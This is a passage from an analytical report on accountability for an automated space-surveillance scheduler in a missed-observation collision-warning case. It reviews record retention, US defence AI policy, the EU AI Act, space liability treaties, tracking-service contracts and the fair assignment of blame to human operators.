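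The last item is also useful to whoever receives the warning. The standard format for close-approach messages has optional fields for the time of the last accepted observation, and buyers should insist that their suppliers fill them in.

Limited storage is not a good reason to keep less data. An orbit takes six numbers and its covariance another 21, so a copy of a 50,000-object catalogue takes about 11 MB. Saving a copy every ten minutes would take about 570 GB a year, which fits on one inexpensive drive.

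The Space Operations Command directive sets no period for keeping records and refers instead to the Air Force's general rules. The 1972 Liability Convention, the treaty on damage caused by space objects, is a better guide to how long an investigator might need them. A state normally has one year to present a claim, counted from the damage or from when it identifies the state responsible. If negotiations then don't settle the claim within a year, either side can request a claims commission, so an investigator could still need the records more than two years after a collision.

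Three years is a sensible minimum for keeping routine logs. Incident records should be kept until everyone involved has closed the matter. Software versions, weights and approvals should be kept for as long as the system is in service, plus three years. The provider and the warning service hold part of the evidence, so their contracts need to specify the same retention periods.

### US defence policy

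The best-known American rule on military autonomy, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), probably does not cover Alder's case. It applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems and their use of force, and neither a radar that tracks satellites nor its scheduler applies force.

That boundary may move. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, so a newer version may have replaced the 2023 text. CSIS wants the rules to treat the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps that leads to an attack, as a weapon system in its own right. A scheduler that supplies targeting data might then fall within the directive, while one that only maintains a debris catalogue presumably would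 not.

There is no agreed international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that the update should tighten the existing definitions, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

Two other changes in 2026 affect developers more directly. The June memorandum also bars companies from disabling AI models that the military has deployed (Constantin, 2026, *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*). If the developer in the Alder case discovered a dangerous fault the next day, it would probably have to persuade its customer to switch the model off. The military would hold the power to stop the system, and therefore much of the responsibility for leaving it running. Separate guidance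 on AI-assisted development of mission software took effect on 8 September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). It concerns how developers write a scheduler, so it is unlikely to settle who is responsible for a missed observation.

The department also adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, which are not limited to weapons. Under these principles, people remain responsible for how they develop and use AI, and AI methods must be traceable. The principles fit this case better than the weapons directive does, although a buyer should confirm that later policy has kept them.

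### The EU AI Act and the space treaties

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. Many sensor companies sell to both armed forces and satellite operators, and a European company that uses one scheduler for both cannot rely on this exclusion. The Act may apply to that scheduler but require little, because its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and its list of critical infrastructure covers digital networks, road traffic and utilities but does not name satellite tracking.

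The 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies, which they have to authorise and continually supervise. This clearly covers Alder and Birch, and a telescope in orbit, but it is less certain whether it covers a radar on the ground. The treaty contains no general duty to track objects or to warn other operators of collisions. Its closest provision is a duty to report phenomena in space that could endanger astronauts.

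The Liability Convention has two standards. For damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight, the launching state pays whether or not anyone was at fault. For damage to another satellite, it pays only if the damage was its own fault or that of people for whom it is responsible. (A launching state is one that launches an object, pays for the launch, or provides the territory or facility.)

There is nothing to claim in the Alder case because the Convention defines "damage" as death, injury, or loss of or damage to property, and Birch's operator lost only some fuel and a morning's work. If the satellites had collided, Birch's state could have claimed against Alder's launching state, but it would have had to prove fault, which the Convention does not define. Birch's state could have argued that keeping the burn secret was careless. Alder's side could have replied that no binding rule required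 disclosure and that Birch's operator had four and a half hours to move.

The state that ran the tracking network would owe nothing under the Convention for the late warning, unless it was also one of Alder's launching states, because its radar did not physically cause the damage. The network's records could still help decide the claim by showing who knew what and when. There is little precedent. After an American and a Russian satellite collided in 2009, neither country is known to have brought a claim.

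### TraCSS and the proposed EU Space Act

By November 2026, TraCSS had 90 pilot organisations with more than 15,580 satellites, and accounts for 13 national governments, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Traffic Coordination System for Space* (2026). The system's terms put most of the risk on the user. The service comes "as is", with no promise of error-free data or uninterrupted operation, and depends on continued funding from Congress. The Office of Space Commerce can close an account without notice. Users agree to make reasonable efforts to submit accurate data and to update it promptly, and they always decide for themselves whether to manoeuvre.

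The Office of Space Commerce also states that the US government is immune from any lawsuit over providing or receiving tracking data. A US statute on military space data, section 2274 of title 10, gives similar protection to companies acting for the United States. A commercial radar company working under a government contract might therefore be immune too, but it would not be when selling directly to Birch's operator. A lawyer should check this before anyone relies on it.

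The proposed EU Space Act would set safety rules for space activities, but it is not yet law. The European Commission sent the proposal to the other EU institutions on 26 June 2025, as the Council of the European Union's *Regulation on the safety, resilience and sustainability of space activities* (2026) records. In May 2026, governments still disagreed about its scope and how to treat satellites with both civil and military uses, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Update (May 2026)* (2026). The EU's space commissioner hoped for agreement in the second half of the year, according to Agence Europe's *Member States note progress on Space Act*.

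The European Parliament's industry committee backed its version of the EU Space Act by 72 votes to one in November, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years* (2026). But EU governments rejected another compromise text in December, according to SatNews' *EU Governments Reject Third Rewrite of Proposed EU Space Act* (2026).

Even if the act passes, it may not cover the companies that issue collision warnings. The Council, which represents the governments, proposed excluding providers of collision-avoidance services entirely, according to a comparison by the law firm Gleiss Lutz. If that exclusion survives, a private company that sent Birch a late warning would have no duties under the act, though Alder's owner might have new ones.

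### What "best effort" buys

Birch's operator could also pay for its own observations. Satcat's *Sensor Tasking* describes a service that lets customers on the top subscription tier request observations of a particular object. Satcat manages the tasking centrally and serves requests "on a best-effort basis". Success depends on the weather, the object's size, and whether a sensor can see it. The customer receives an orbit with its covariance, and these stay private unless the customer shares them.

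These are reasonable terms for a company that cannot control clouds. But "best effort" covers failures as different as cloud blocking the view, the provider giving the slot to another customer, and the request going to a broken sensor. In each case, the customer sees only that no new orbit has arrived. Satcat's description does not mention a report on failed attempts. The service also would not have helped Birch's operator overnight, because the operator had no reason to ask about Alder until the warning arrived.

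Buyers can fairly easily check the quality of the orbits they receive. An operator whose satellite carries a GPS receiver can request observations of that satellite and compare the resulting orbit with the GPS positions. The errors should match the stated covariance.

The success rate takes longer to establish. If 30 of 50 requests produce an orbit, the true rate is probably between about 46% and 72%. The requests should also resemble the ones that matter, because success with a large satellite on a clear night is little evidence of success with a small one at short notice.

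Whether the provider really tried to make an observation is the hardest thing to verify, so the contract has to cover it. A buyer should ask for an acceptance or refusal before the observation window opens, the time and sensor of each attempt, a reason for every failure, and the customer's rank when requests compete. Joint Commercial Operations sets a similar standard for commercial images of the ground, with a checklist that includes whether suppliers document and justify any departure from the requested resolution. In the Alder case, a refusal at 21:30 would have left the scheduler over an hour and a half to find another sensor.

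### Blame without control

Suppose an inquiry finds that the operator on shift "failed to restore" Alder's observation slot. The replan at 21:22 had changed 40 tasks, and Alder's slot was 13 minutes away. Checking each change properly takes 30 seconds, so the operator would have needed 20 minutes to check them all. The software did not flag the change to Alder's slot, because Alder was still within its maximum gap between observations.

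In her 2019 paper of that name, Elish uses "moral crumple zone" to describe how the nearest person takes the blame for a system's failure and so protects the system's reputation. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples to protect the driver. Matthias describes a further difficulty for trained policies in *The responsibility gap* (2004). If nobody could have predicted what a learning machine would do, it may be unfair to blame anyone.

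The comparison with a ship's captain, who answers for a sailor's mistake, fits the commander better than the operator. A captain can train the crew, change the watch and refuse to sail, whereas the operator on shift chose neither the software nor the staffing. This weakens the reply that operators accept responsibility when they take the job. Answering for a result is also different from deserving punishment for it. A commander can owe Birch's operator an explanation and a remedy without having done anything blameworthy.

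Operators should have to explain decisions they could actually make, such as ignoring a critical alert for half an hour. Otherwise, as some fear, they may stop paying attention. But blaming them for choices they could not have reviewed encourages them to override the scheduler whenever they are in doubt, or to keep quiet about mistakes, and either would make the network worse. A fair inquiry would consider whether a competent colleague would have acted differently, and whether the operator had the information, time and authority to act; in the Alder case, the operator had the authority but lacked the information and time.

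Matthias's responsibility gap is also narrower here than it looks. Whoever approved the swapping rule had weeks to work out the earlier estimate of one unseen manoeuvre every three nights, even though nobody could have predicted that the scheduler would drop Alder at 21:22. The estimate needed only the number of swaps a night, the failure rate of commercial requests, how often satellites like Alder manoeuvre, and the length of the observation gap.

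Moving the blame up to the people who approve rules can leave nobody accountable when a committee, a supplier and two successive commanders have all approved the same rule. Each weight, maximum gap and displacement rule therefore needs one named owner, and when that person changes jobs, a successor should have to sign for it or change it.
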